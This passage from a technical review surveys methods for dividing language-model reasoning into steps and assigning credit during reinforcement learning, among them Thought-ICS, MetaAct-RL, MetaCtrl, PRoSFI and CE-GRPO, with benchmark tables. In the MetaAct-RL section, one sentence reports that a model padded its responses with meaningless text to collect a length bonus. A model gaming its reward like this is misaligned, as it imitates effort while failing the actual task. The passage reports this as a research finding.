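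ACPO can also merge steps according to the surprisal of their opening tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the opening tokens have low surprisal, ACPO treats the step as a routine continuation and joins it to the previous one, while a step with high-surprisal opening tokens stays separate. Luo and colleagues mention this merging only in their conclusion and say that its effectiveness as a standalone method needs more investigation.

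The rule could fail because a step with a predictable opening can still go wrong later. In the pens solution, the opening of the subtraction is completely predictable, so the rule would merge the subtraction with the multiplication, and the combined step would have an advantage of −0.4.

Once it has the steps, ACPO measures how much each one changes the model's score for the correct answer. It uses this to adjust the rollout's advantage, and it encourages more varied wording in steps that appear to help. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared it with the same model trained with GRPO:

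| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 34.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.8 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 57.6 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Average | 30.8 | 44.8 | 51.4 |

ACPO leads GRPO by 6.6 points, but the two methods differ in more than segmentation. ACPO trains in two stages, gives more weight to confident tokens in the second, and uses parts of successful solutions as starting points for difficult problems. No experiment changed only the segmentation, so the lead cannot be attributed to better boundaries.

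Luo and colleagues prefer to find steps in free text because a required format "can be rigid and may constrain model performance", but they did not test this claim. He and Li's results only partly support it. Their "Step 1" and "Step 2" headings did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, which used them correctly in 99.6% of solutions. Gemma-4-E2B-it used them correctly in only 75.4%, so the format was less reliable for that model, but there was no sign that it harmed the reasoning.

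For solutions without valid headings, He and Li look for repeated section titles such as "Analysis" and "Conclusion". If there are none, they treat the whole response as one step. This avoids guessing at boundaries but removes any distinction between the response's parts.

### Seven recurring kinds of step

Dividing free text into steps also lets researchers study the steps models write without a prescribed format. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) collected 44,662 reasoning traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

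They started a new span wherever a sentence opened with a common three-word phrase. To qualify, a phrase had to appear in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and all its words had to be among the 2,000 most common. This produced 5,464 phrases. A second model turned the phrases into numerical representations of their meaning, and a clustering program sorted them into seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators:

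| Operator | Example opening | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think" | Starts a new line of work |
| Qualifying | "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Grounding | "the question is" | Returns to known facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "for example if" | Tries out a possibility |
| Backtracking | "wait let me" | Signals a possible mistake |
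| Constraining | "now we need" | States a necessary condition |

All seven groups appeared in every model. When three language models classified held-out spans using only descriptions and example phrases, they chose the right group 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The number seven is partly a product of the method, though, because Lee and colleagues tried between six and eleven groups and kept the number that gave the best agreement with a language-model judge.

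When a step opens with "wait", it is usually a local check rather than a change of strategy. A judge examined 1,294 backtracking spans from science questions and found that 85.4% rechecked a single calculation, fact or claim, while only 1.6% abandoned the model's overall strategy. Starting a new step at "wait" may therefore separate a calculation from its correction.

Operator labels do not reliably indicate which steps deserve credit. Lee and colleagues classed initiating, grounding, inferring and constraining as "committal" operators, and the other three as "reflective". On easy problems, the share of committal operators exceeded that of reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces but by only 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, the difference between correct and incorrect traces was small and not statistically significant. A fixed reward for inferring or a fixed penalty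 for backtracking would therefore be hard to justify. Lee and colleagues label traces after they are written and train classifiers on the labels to predict which model wrote a trace and whether its answer is correct. They do not use the labels to train the reasoning models. In other systems, the model has to choose a type for each step as it writes.

### Writing one thought at a time

The other approach has the model mark the boundaries as it writes. Some training methods, including the one in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), have the model put numbered tags around each step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, use ordinary paragraphs instead. They found that small models often followed tagging instructions inconsistently.

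They describe the writing process as a Thought MDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A Thought MDP has four parts:

- The state is the question and all the thoughts written so far.
- The action is a sequence of tokens that forms one complete thought.
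- The new state is the old text with the new thought added to the end.
- The reward is 1 or 0 and comes only when the model gives its answer or reaches the maximum number of thoughts.

Only the set of actions differs from the usual description, in which each token is an action; the language model stays the same.

The prompt instructs the model to write one step per paragraph, with a blank line between steps. Each step must contain "a single observation, calculation, or deduction". Generation stops at each paragraph break. The program then saves the step, adds it to the prefix and has the model continue the same response.

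The program attaches a paragraph to the previous thought if the paragraph contains only a displayed equation or a separator line, or if the previous thought ended with a colon or a bare connective such as "Thus". A thought can have up to 2,048 tokens, and a solution can have up to 500 thoughts. The medians were much lower, at 26 to 79 tokens per thought and 5 to 10 thoughts per solution, depending on the model.

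The boundary is still a blank line, as in the simplest method for cutting finished text, but here the model is told in advance what a blank line means. Stopping there should have little effect in itself, since the next call continues from the same text under the same prompt. The instruction to put one operation in each paragraph mostly determines where the steps divide. In the pens problem, a model that follows this instruction would put the multiplication and subtraction in separate paragraphs, and the blank-line rule would then give the multiplication its own advantage of +0.1.

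### Can a model find its own first mistake?

Samanta and colleagues tested whether these boundaries help a model correct itself. Their method, Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts (Thought-ICS), works in a loop:

1. The model writes a solution one thought at a time.
2. A verifier decides whether the final answer is correct. If it is, the loop ends.
3. The model reads its solution as a numbered list and names the first step that it cannot justify.
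4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining prefix.

In one example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was solving for the distance between two parallel lines. It used an incorrect method in step 3 but identified step 4 as the error. It restarted with step 3 still in place and got another wrong answer. In the next round, it identified step 3 as the error, switched to a different formula and got the correct distance, 7.

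Thought-ICS keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas related work at Meta resamples from thought boundaries to train the model. Thought-ICS therefore tests whether step boundaries help a model locate and repair errors, not whether they improve credit assignment during training.

The comparison method, Token-ICS, starts with the same solution joined into one continuous response. The model must quote the exact words where the first error begins instead of giving a step number. A program searches for the quotation, deletes the text from that point on and lets the model continue. If the program cannot find the quotation, the attempt fails.

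Samanta and colleagues tested eight models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems from six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AMC23, AIME and the hardest level of MATH500), word problems (MathQA), common sense (CSQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the main experiment, an oracle verifier with access to the correct answers signalled to the model when its answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

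The table combines the results across all 540 problems. The last column shows how often Token-ICS failed to produce a usable location:

| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Token-ICS (%) | Thought-ICS (%) | Failed locations in Token-ICS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 27.8 | 44.8 | 56.9 | 46 |
| Llama 8B | 32.4 | 56.5 | 63.0 | 19 |
| Llama 70B | 62.2 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 5 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.0 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 58 |
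| Qwen 14B | 56.7 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 18 |
| Qwen 32B | 60.9 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58.3 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.8 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 21 |

Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, and it corrected 34% more wrong solutions than Token-ICS. Its lead was largest for Llama 3B and Qwen 7B, where about half of the Token-ICS locations failed. The lead was one or two points for Llama 70B and the two larger Qwen models, where far fewer failed.

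To measure how well the models located errors, Samanta and colleagues asked three Claude models where the first error was. They used the step that at least two chose, or the median if all three differed. All three agreed 68% of the time. A location counted as successful if the remaining text was a clean prefix, meaning that it stopped before the first error. Thought-ICS left a clean prefix 65.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Token-ICS. Thought-ICS was 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer from a clean prefix as from one that still contained the error.

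Most of that 18-point gap comes from failed quotations. With Thought-ICS, 0.8% of locations failed, compared with 26.9% with Token-ICS. On solutions where both methods produced a usable location, the published figures for the eight models imply clean-prefix rates of about 68% for Thought-ICS and 65% for Token-ICS. Numbered steps did modestly help models with at least 14 billion parameters, which restarted too late 25% of the time with them and 30% without them. Smaller models showed no clear benefit.

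Numbered steps therefore helped in this experiment mainly because models could refer to them reliably, which is useful for any system that needs to return to a particular point. But both methods started from text that the model had written one thought at a time, so the experiment can't show how stepwise writing compares with free-form chain-of-thought, or whether it improves the first answer.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the oracle, which lets a model keep trying until it succeeds. On GPQA, Llama 8B rose from 21% to 67% with Thought-ICS and to 61% with Token-ICS. GPQA questions have four options, so ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Samanta and colleagues also report that a majority vote over ten samples scored lower overall, but voting doesn't use the oracle's feedback about which answers are wrong. A fairer comparison would let the model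 start from scratch each time the oracle rejected an answer.

### Correction without an oracle

Without access to the correct answer, the model has to decide for itself whether to revise. Samanta and colleagues had each model write questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answer them without looking at the solution, and then judge the result. This check accepted 89% of correct first answers and flagged 59% of wrong ones, so the other 41% never reached the correction stage. With a simpler check, reviewing the whole solution at once, models also became much worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds.

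Thought-ICS-F, the version for this setting, includes the model's comments from checking and locating the error in the next attempt's input. It raised accuracy by 15.9 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 22.2 for GPT-OSS 120B. None of the Llama and Qwen models gained more than 3.9 points, and Llama 3B lost 0.4.

Samanta and colleagues compared Thought-ICS-F with two methods that rewrite the entire solution. Self-Refine prompts the model to criticise its answer and try again, while Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) uses separate checking questions. Thought-ICS-F beat both by more than 3 points on Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. On the GPT-OSS models, it beat CoVe by 16.1 and 18.5 points, but its lead over Self-Refine was within the margin of error. CoVe beat Thought-ICS-F on the two smallest models, by 6.9 points on Llama 3B and 3.1 on Qwen 7B.

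Much of GPT-OSS's large improvement may have come from giving the models another opportunity to reason. They normally reason in a separate section before they answer, but Samanta and colleagues left that section empty so that all the work would be visible in the solution. Self-Refine, which doesn't use step boundaries, raised GPT-OSS 120B from 28% to 78% on AIME, while Thought-ICS-F reached 83%.

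## What changes when steps have types or are written as code or logic?

A paragraph break marks where a step ends, but it gives a training program no information about what the step does or whether it is correct. Some methods therefore restrict how the model writes. The model may have to pick each step from a short list of moves, or write it in a form that a program can check. The subtraction in the pens problem could take any of these forms:

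| Form | The subtraction step | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Separated prose | 96 pens minus 15 faulty ones leaves 81. | Where the step starts and ends |
| Typed step | Forward reasoning: 96 pens minus 15 faulty ones leaves 81. | Whether the type is on the list |
| Formal logic | From total = 96, faulty = 15 and good = total − faulty, conclude good = 81. | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises it names |
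| Code | good = total - faulty | Whether the line runs, and what value it produces |

Each of these checks misses some errors. For example, code that leaves out the faulty pens and divides 96 by 9 runs without an error. The restrictions also mean that the model usually has to learn the format from thousands of examples, and that a formatting mistake can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

### Choosing what kind of step to write

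Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct-RL*, treat reasoning as a series of choices among three kinds of step, which they call meta-actions:

- **Forward reasoning** continues the solution.
- **Critique** comments on earlier reasoning.
- **Refinement** rewrites earlier reasoning, either directly or in response to a critique.

As in the Thought MDP, each action adds one step to the text. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24,307 example solutions to teach these moves. One model solved each problem, a second criticised the solution, and the first revised it. A final stage smoothed the transitions so that the result read as continuous reasoning. In their example, a critique begins "Wait, let's check this calculation", with no label for its type. The types therefore influence what the model learns to do, but the correctness check still covers only the final answer.

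Xi and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward. The model drifted back towards plain forward reasoning, and its responses became shorter. The full version of MetaAct-RL reversed the drift:

| Model | Forward reasoning | Critique | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 65.4% | 31.9% | 2.7% |
| After training with the outcome reward alone | 73.4% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
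| After full MetaAct-RL | 54.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

The full version adds a reward for length. For each problem, the program divides the length of a response by the average length of 16 responses from the fine-tuned model, and limits the ratio to between 0.5 and 1.5. A correct answer earns 1 plus the ratio, and a wrong answer loses half the ratio. When long responses earned a bonus whether or not they were correct, the model padded its output with meaningless text. When the ratio had no upper limit, responses grew to the maximum of 1,024 tokens and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 25.0% to 8.5%.

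The other addition changes where rollouts begin. Half start from the problem as usual, and the rest start just after a mistake in a solution that eventually reached the right answer. In the pens problem, the model might have to continue from "96 − 15 = 71". Dividing 71 by 9 gives the wrong answer, so the model can succeed only by correcting the mistake.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

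| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with forward reasoning only | 34.2 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with correction of whole solutions | 37.8 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the three meta-actions | 37.1 | 54.0 |
| MetaAct-RL | 42.2 | 60.7 |

MetaAct-RL beat training with forward reasoning alone by 8.0 and 7.2 points. On the small model, fine-tuning on the example solutions alone beat forward reasoning with reinforcement learning by 2.8 points, so the examples account for a good part of that lead. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.3% to 35.8%, a difference of about two of the 30 questions. On the 2025 AIME, the lead was 1.3 points.

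These results provide little evidence about credit for individual steps. The training objective multiplies the log-probability of every action by the reward that follows it, and the reward for correctness and length comes only at the end. Restarts do narrow the update, because the text before the restart point is left out of it. Their position also matters. On the three benchmarks that Xi and colleagues used for this comparison, the small model averaged 42.1% with restarts after mistakes, 39.4% with no restarts and 39.3% with restarts at ordinary forward steps.

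### Steering a reasoner from outside

Typed moves can also belong to a separate model. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, leave the reasoning model's weights frozen and train a controller with 4 billion parameters to steer it. After an initial stretch of reasoning, the program pauses generation wherever a blank line follows a full stop or question mark. The controller reads the latest reasoning and picks one of four actions:

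| Action | Effect on the reasoner |
|---|---|
| Continue | Adds nothing |
| Fast think | Adds a request to keep only the essential derivation and avoid repetition |
| Skip think | Adds a request to go to the answer with the minimum necessary reasoning |
| Stop think | Adds a request to state the conclusion briefly and finish |

The controller doesn't supply any of the solution. It learns by GRPO, with groups of eight attempts at each problem. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1. A correct one gets 1 plus a bonus that depends on its length. The bonus is 0.5 for the shortest correct attempt in the group, zero for the longest, and something in between for the others. For example, in a group of four with correct attempts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and two wrong ones, the rewards are 1.5, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0.125. The program follows Dr. GRPO and only subtracts the mean, so the advantages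 are 1.375, 0.875, −1.125 and −1.125.

MetaCtrl's controller takes discrete, typed actions, but every action in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If the controller correctly chooses "continue" ten times and then stops the reasoner too early, all eleven decisions get the same penalty.

Even so, the controller roughly halved the amount of text while usually improving accuracy. The table gives averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks, with a slightly different set for the Qwen3 models:

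| Frozen reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 59.0 | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3 | 62.1 | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 70.5 | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 74.1 | −53.7% |

Training used only the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the reasoner, so the controller's policy transferred to reasoners it had never steered. The accuracy figures for the reasoners without the controller come from earlier papers, though Wen and colleagues matched those papers' settings.

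Training mostly taught the controller to let the reasoner continue uninterrupted. On the hardest level of the MATH-500 benchmark, the share of "continue" choices rose from 0.6% before training to 77.2% after, while "fast think" fell from 86.9% to 7.6%. The position of the pauses also affected accuracy and response length. When the controller intervened at transition words, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 71.2%. When it intervened every 300 tokens, responses were 27% longer than with no controller.

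Adding a "check" action to MetaCtrl's list of moves lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 56.7% to 42.7% and on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from 42.4% to 38.2%. In MetaAct-RL, by contrast, encouraging critique helped, probably because its small Llama models rarely checked their work without training, while the reasoners under MetaCtrl already do so at length. Which types of step are worth including seems to depend on what the model already does.

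### Steps that a prover can check

A type describes the purpose of a step. To check its content, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, have the model accompany its prose with a list of formal claims. Their method, Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates (PRoSFI), uses four fields for each step:

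- an identifier, so that later steps can refer to it
- its dependencies, meaning the premises or earlier steps it relies on
- its conclusion, written as a logical formula
- the rule of inference that leads to the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues tested PRoSFI on logic puzzles rather than arithmetic, but the correct subtraction from the pens problem would look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "s2",
  "dependencies": ["s1", "h3", "h4"],
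  "conclusion": "good_pens = 81",
  "rule": "Subtraction"
}
```

Here s1 is the earlier conclusion that total_pens = 96. Premise h3 is faulty_pens = 15, and premise h4 is good_pens = total_pens − faulty_pens. A step must have fewer than five dependencies, which keeps it small, and the last step must match one of the answer options.

After the model has finished, a program turns each step into a separate problem for an automated prover, which checks whether the step's dependencies imply its conclusion. The model does not have to write the proof. If the model had concluded that good_pens = 71, the prover would reject that step. The division that follows would still pass, because 71 good pens divided by 9 does give 7 full bags.

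The program then combines the checks into one reward for the whole response:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, and the prover verifies every step | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, but at least one step fails | 0.3 |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 0.1 |
| Invalid format or another failure | 0.0 |

The earlier rollout that multiplied 12 by 8 and got 98 but still reached the correct answer of 9 bags might be grouped with two flawless solutions and one wrong answer. An ordinary outcome reward would give it the same advantage as the flawless solutions, +0.58. PRoSFI gives the flawless solutions a reward of 1, this rollout 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.1. The rollout's advantage becomes −0.74, so training now discourages it. Although PRoSFI checks each step separately, GRPO still applies the −0.74 to every token, including the subtraction and division that were correct given the earlier number.

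Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles with every premise given in both English and formal notation. They tested it on ProverQA's hard problems and on a more difficult set called Extra. They counted a response as sound if its answer was correct and a separate language model, GPT-OSS-120B, found no invalid reasoning in it.

| Training | Accuracy, Hard | Soundness, Hard | Accuracy, Extra | Soundness, Extra |
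|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning, outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Full proofs in Lean | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Trained with the outcome reward, the model answered about nine in ten of the hard problems correctly, but mostly through unsound reasoning. In one example, it inferred that a character was selfless because she was "not self-centered", which the premises did not establish. PRoSFI barely changed accuracy on these problems but more than tripled soundness. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie, soundness with eight characters rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

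The soundness scores depend on a language model's judgement. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found only two that were too strict, both on PRoSFI responses. Even when a prover verifies the formal claims, the written reasoning may be unsound, because the claims may leave out part of it.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the PRoSFI model both wrote structured steps and earned reward for valid ones, while the free-form model did neither. To separate the two effects, the comparison would need a model that wrote the same four fields but received only an outcome reward.

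The row for Lean shows that a stricter format can reduce performance. Lean is a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs. When Chen and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model to write complete Lean proofs, it earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard problems and 4.4% of Extra problems. The few successful proofs were typically a single call to an automated tactic and had little connection to the model's written reasoning. PRoSFI avoids this problem by leaving the proofs to the prover.

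Formal notation can also be a poor way to teach reasoning. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares fine-tuning on ordinary-language solutions with fine-tuning on solutions in logical symbols, and finds ordinary language particularly effective at conveying core reasoning patterns. PRoSFI combines prose with short formulas, which is one compromise.

### Sending credit to the step that failed

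A program that can verify steps separately can also give them separate credit. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this with PROOF-R1, whose steps contain almost the same fields as PRoSFI's, but two differences affect the credit.

PROOF-R1 requires a conclusion to pass verification before later steps can rely on it. In the failed pens rollout, the prover rejects 71, so the division that uses 71 fails too. PRoSFI would have passed the division. PROOF-R1 also scores each step separately, from 0 for a malformed step to 1 for a step that is valid, names the right rule and makes progress.

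The other difference is that PROOF-R1 traces the dependencies backwards from the final answer and gives outcome credit only to the steps it reaches. If a model works out how many pens are in six boxes and never uses the result, that step gets no share of the credit for a correct answer. This requires every step to list its dependencies. However, the model writes these lists itself, and the program cannot check whether the model actually relied on the steps it named.

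*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into larger pieces. For each question, the model writes one argument that a statement is true, one that it is false and one that the premises don't settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments. Each argument receives its own advantage in addition to one shared by the whole response, so a sound argument can receive positive local credit even when the final answer is wrong. VeriLogic beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 1.83% on Qwen3-8B, 6.39% on Qwen3-4B and 5.00% on Llama-3.1-8B. The full system can also repair a rejected proof up to three times at test time, so these gains do not come from credit assignment alone.

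Verification also does not establish whether a step is useful, since a step that only repeats a premise is valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore judges steps on whether they add new information as well as on whether they are valid. Each step pairs a prose explanation with a statement for the solver Z3.

In formal mathematics, a model can write its whole solution as a formal proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats each tactic, a single command in a Lean proof, as a step and rewards it according to Lean's feedback. This improved results on the theorem-proving benchmarks MiniF2F and ProofNet. The models wrote only Lean, without long reasoning in prose, so the method does not yet extend to the reasoning that most language models produce.

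### Steps as executable code

Code gives intermediate steps definite values. The pens solution takes three lines:

```python
total = 12 * 8
good = total - 15
bags = good // 9
```

A Python interpreter shows that the variables become 96, 81 and 9. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) uses such values to train models to predict what a program will do. If a model predicts that "good" will be 71, the interpreter's output shows exactly which line it got wrong. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also rewards correct predictions about intermediate steps. Its 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as 32-billion-parameter models on tests of code reasoning, and its success rate at writing programs was up to 5.9% higher than that of strong alternatives.

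In both cases, the question includes the program. When a model has to write the code, an interpreter can run it but cannot check whether it represents the problem correctly.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, studied this problem in geometry, where a model has to read a diagram before it can reason about it. They tested whether giving models code that described the diagram improved their accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 49.4% with the diagram alone and 60.6% with the diagram plus code written by the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro. The benefit was smaller for better models, and only 0.7 points for Gemini itself. The smaller models could not yet write code this good themselves. Without the diagram, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 34.6% with its own code and 51.2% with Gemini's.

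Guo and colleagues therefore designed a format called Code-CoT that keeps the diagram available and trains the model to write the code. A response has four parts:

1. Line-numbered code for Matplotlib, a Python drawing library, that reproduces the diagram.
2. A one-line plan.
3. A series of events, each inside tags that state its type.
4. The final answer.

There are four types of event:

| Event | What it does | What the program checks |
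|---|---|---|
| Think | Reasons in ordinary language | Only that the tags are complete and in order |
| Reference | Quotes lines of the diagram code to support a fact | The lines exist, the quotation matches, and there are at most eight |
| Auxiliary | Adds something to the figure, such as a midpoint or a parallel line | The objects it uses already exist, and every new object has working code |
| Coordinate | Places the figure on a coordinate grid | It defines a frame and gives actual numbers |

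One of their examples is a triangle with AB = AC = 13 and BC = 10. Point D lies on BC, 2 units from B, and the task is to find AD. A Code-CoT solution might use a reference event to cite the lines that record the two equal sides, then an auxiliary event to add M, the midpoint of BC. A think event could then calculate that AM = 12 and DM = 3, so AD = √(12² + 3²) = 3√17.

The model could easily make the mistake of assuming that AD is perpendicular to BC, which gives 12. If it does so in a think event, the program does not detect the error. The checks also can't confirm that the code matches the picture. Code-CoT mainly verifies that the model's references and constructions are well formed, and its tags mark precise points where training can branch.

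### Branching at selected events

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 18,302 solutions to teach it the format. Gemini-3.1-Pro converted each diagram into code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the plan, events and answer. A program discarded any solution with a wrong answer, code that did not run or an invalid event.

They then trained the model with Critical-Event Group Relative Policy Optimization (CE-GRPO). Half its training prompts are ordinary problems, which it handles like GRPO. The other half use shared-prefix resampling:

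1. The fine-tuned model solves a set of 2,000 problems twice each.
2. A program selects one event in each solution and deletes that event and everything after it.
3. During training, the model writes four continuations from the remaining text, each ending in an answer.
4. The program rewards each continuation and calculates its advantage relative to the other three.
5. The update changes the probabilities of the new text only.

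Suppose the shared prefix in the pens problem ends after "12 × 8 = 96". Three continuations get 81 and then 9, and the fourth gets 71 and then 7. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful continuation gets +0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. The multiplication gets no credit or blame because it is part of the prompt. The subtraction and the division in the failed continuation still both get −1.73, so the credit is local only in that it excludes the steps before the branch.

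A response with an invalid structure gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, a correct answer earns 1, and the share of valid reference, auxiliary and coordinate events earns up to 0.3 more. Repetition and giving the answer away early reduce the reward. A difference in reward between two continuations can therefore reflect the form of their events as well as their answers.

Branching is useful only if the continuations turn out differently, so it matters which event the program branches from. The program normally selects the first think event, but it switches to another think event if the model's uncertainty there, measured by entropy, was at least one standard deviation higher. It measures entropy relative to other events of the same type because think events have about 7.7 times the average entropy of reference events, which mostly copy text. As a second candidate, the program picks the reference,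 auxiliary or coordinate event where the model was most uncertain. It replaces one candidate at random 15% of the time.

CE-GRPO uses only the first candidate in training, so many branches begin near the start of the reasoning, just after the diagram code and plan. The local advantage for these branches covers most of the solution. The 3,270 prefixes come from the model before reinforcement learning and stay fixed throughout training, so they may become less typical of the model's output as it improves.

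In a separate test on 300 problems, Guo and colleagues picked two events from each solution and resampled from both. Resampling from at least one of them changed the outcome in 28.7% of solutions when CE-GRPO's rule selected the events, and in 22.2% when they were selected at random. The rule did better than chance, but in most solutions neither event it selected was decisive.

### Separating the format from the credit

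Guo and colleagues tested each stage on nine geometry benchmarks. The averages form a ladder in which each row adds something to the one before:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average accuracy | Change | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary format | 67.95 | | |
| Code-CoT prompt, no training | 49.26 | −18.69 | The format |
| Fine-tuned on Code-CoT solutions | 69.55 | +20.29 | Examples of the format |
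| GRPO | 72.61 | +3.06 | Reinforcement learning with uniform credit |
| CE-GRPO | 76.04 | +3.43 | Credit from shared prefixes |

The first three rows measure the effect of the format. Asking the model for Code-CoT without fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by more than a quarter, and fine-tuning raised it to 1.60 points above the original level. That small gain may not come from the format, since stronger models wrote the example solutions.

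The average also combines large gains on some benchmarks with large losses on others. Compared with the original model, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 11.8 points on VisOnlyQA-Syn, which tests whether a model can read synthetic diagrams, and by 7.0 on GeoLaux-mini, whose problems require extra constructions. It lowered accuracy by 11.2 points on Geometry3K and 7.5 on PGPS9K, two collections of standard plane-geometry problems. Writing the diagram as code seems to help when the figure is hard to read or add to, and to lower accuracy on other problems.

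Only the last row measures the effect of credit assignment. GRPO and CE-GRPO start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same format, so the 3.43-point difference comes from how they train, although the comparison is not perfectly controlled because GRPO used eight rollouts per prompt and CE-GRPO four. None of the rows is a free-form model trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems, so the results can't show whether Code-CoT is a better format for reinforcement learning.

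Guo and colleagues also varied how CE-GRPO chooses its branch points. Some responses end without a valid answer and count as wrong, which complicates the results. The last column estimates accuracy on completed responses by dividing the average score by the share that finished:

| Method | Average accuracy | Unfinished responses | Accuracy when finished (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.61 | 4.22% | 76 |
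| Branching at random events | 72.48 | 12.31% | 83 |
| Branching by entropy alone | 72.83 | 10.26% | 81 |
| Branching by event type and position | 74.26 | 7.07% | 80 |
| CE-GRPO, combining both | 76.04 | 4.73% | 80 |

Random branching scored no better overall than GRPO, so resampling from a shared prefix was not enough to improve the score. This appears to be because many more responses failed to finish. Among finished responses, random branching has the highest estimated score, though that estimate is probably too high because the unfinished responses are likely to include many of the hardest problems. Still, it suggests that CE-GRPO's selection rule outperforms random branching mostly by producing more complete answers, rather than by finding the steps that matter most.

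CE-GRPO's lead over GRPO is better supported, because the two methods left similar shares of responses unfinished and CE-GRPO was still 3.9 points more accurate on the responses that finished.

### Where the gains were large

CE-GRPO's lead over GRPO came mainly from three of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | GRPO | CE-GRPO | CE-GRPO minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLaux-mini | 84.24 | 75.45 | 90.61 | +15.16 |
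| MM-Math | 78.51 | 70.88 | 80.32 | +9.44 |
| GeoQA | 87.53 | 86.60 | 92.44 | +5.84 |
| VisOnlyQA-Real | 70.85 | 71.86 | 74.24 | +2.38 |
| PGPS9K | 52.10 | 66.30 | 66.90 | +0.60 |
| MathVerse | 55.08 | 61.85 | 62.44 | +0.59 |
| MathVista-GPS | 81.48 | 86.11 | 86.57 | +0.46 |
| VisOnlyQA-Syn | 62.89 | 64.19 | 63.47 | −0.72 |
| Geometry3K | 53.31 | 70.29 | 67.40 | −2.89 |

The two largest leads are on problems with long chains of dependent steps, which fits the idea that local credit matters more in longer solutions. Guo and colleagues find that CE-GRPO's lead grows by 3.77 points for each additional event in its average response.

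Much of that pattern comes from GRPO getting worse. On GeoLaux-mini and MM-Math, GRPO scored 8.8 and 7.6 points below the fine-tuned model it started from, while CE-GRPO scored 6.4 and 1.8 points above it. Uniform credit may have damaged the model's existing skills by penalising sound constructions whenever a later step failed. However, the trend rests on only nine benchmarks, which differ in subject and difficulty as well as length.

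## How can final answers reveal which step mattered?

CE-GRPO restarts the model from one selected event and gives all the new text the same credit. Restarting from every step boundary would measure each step separately. The only feedback needed would be whether each continuation reaches the right answer, but this would take many continuations.

### Sampling from every boundary

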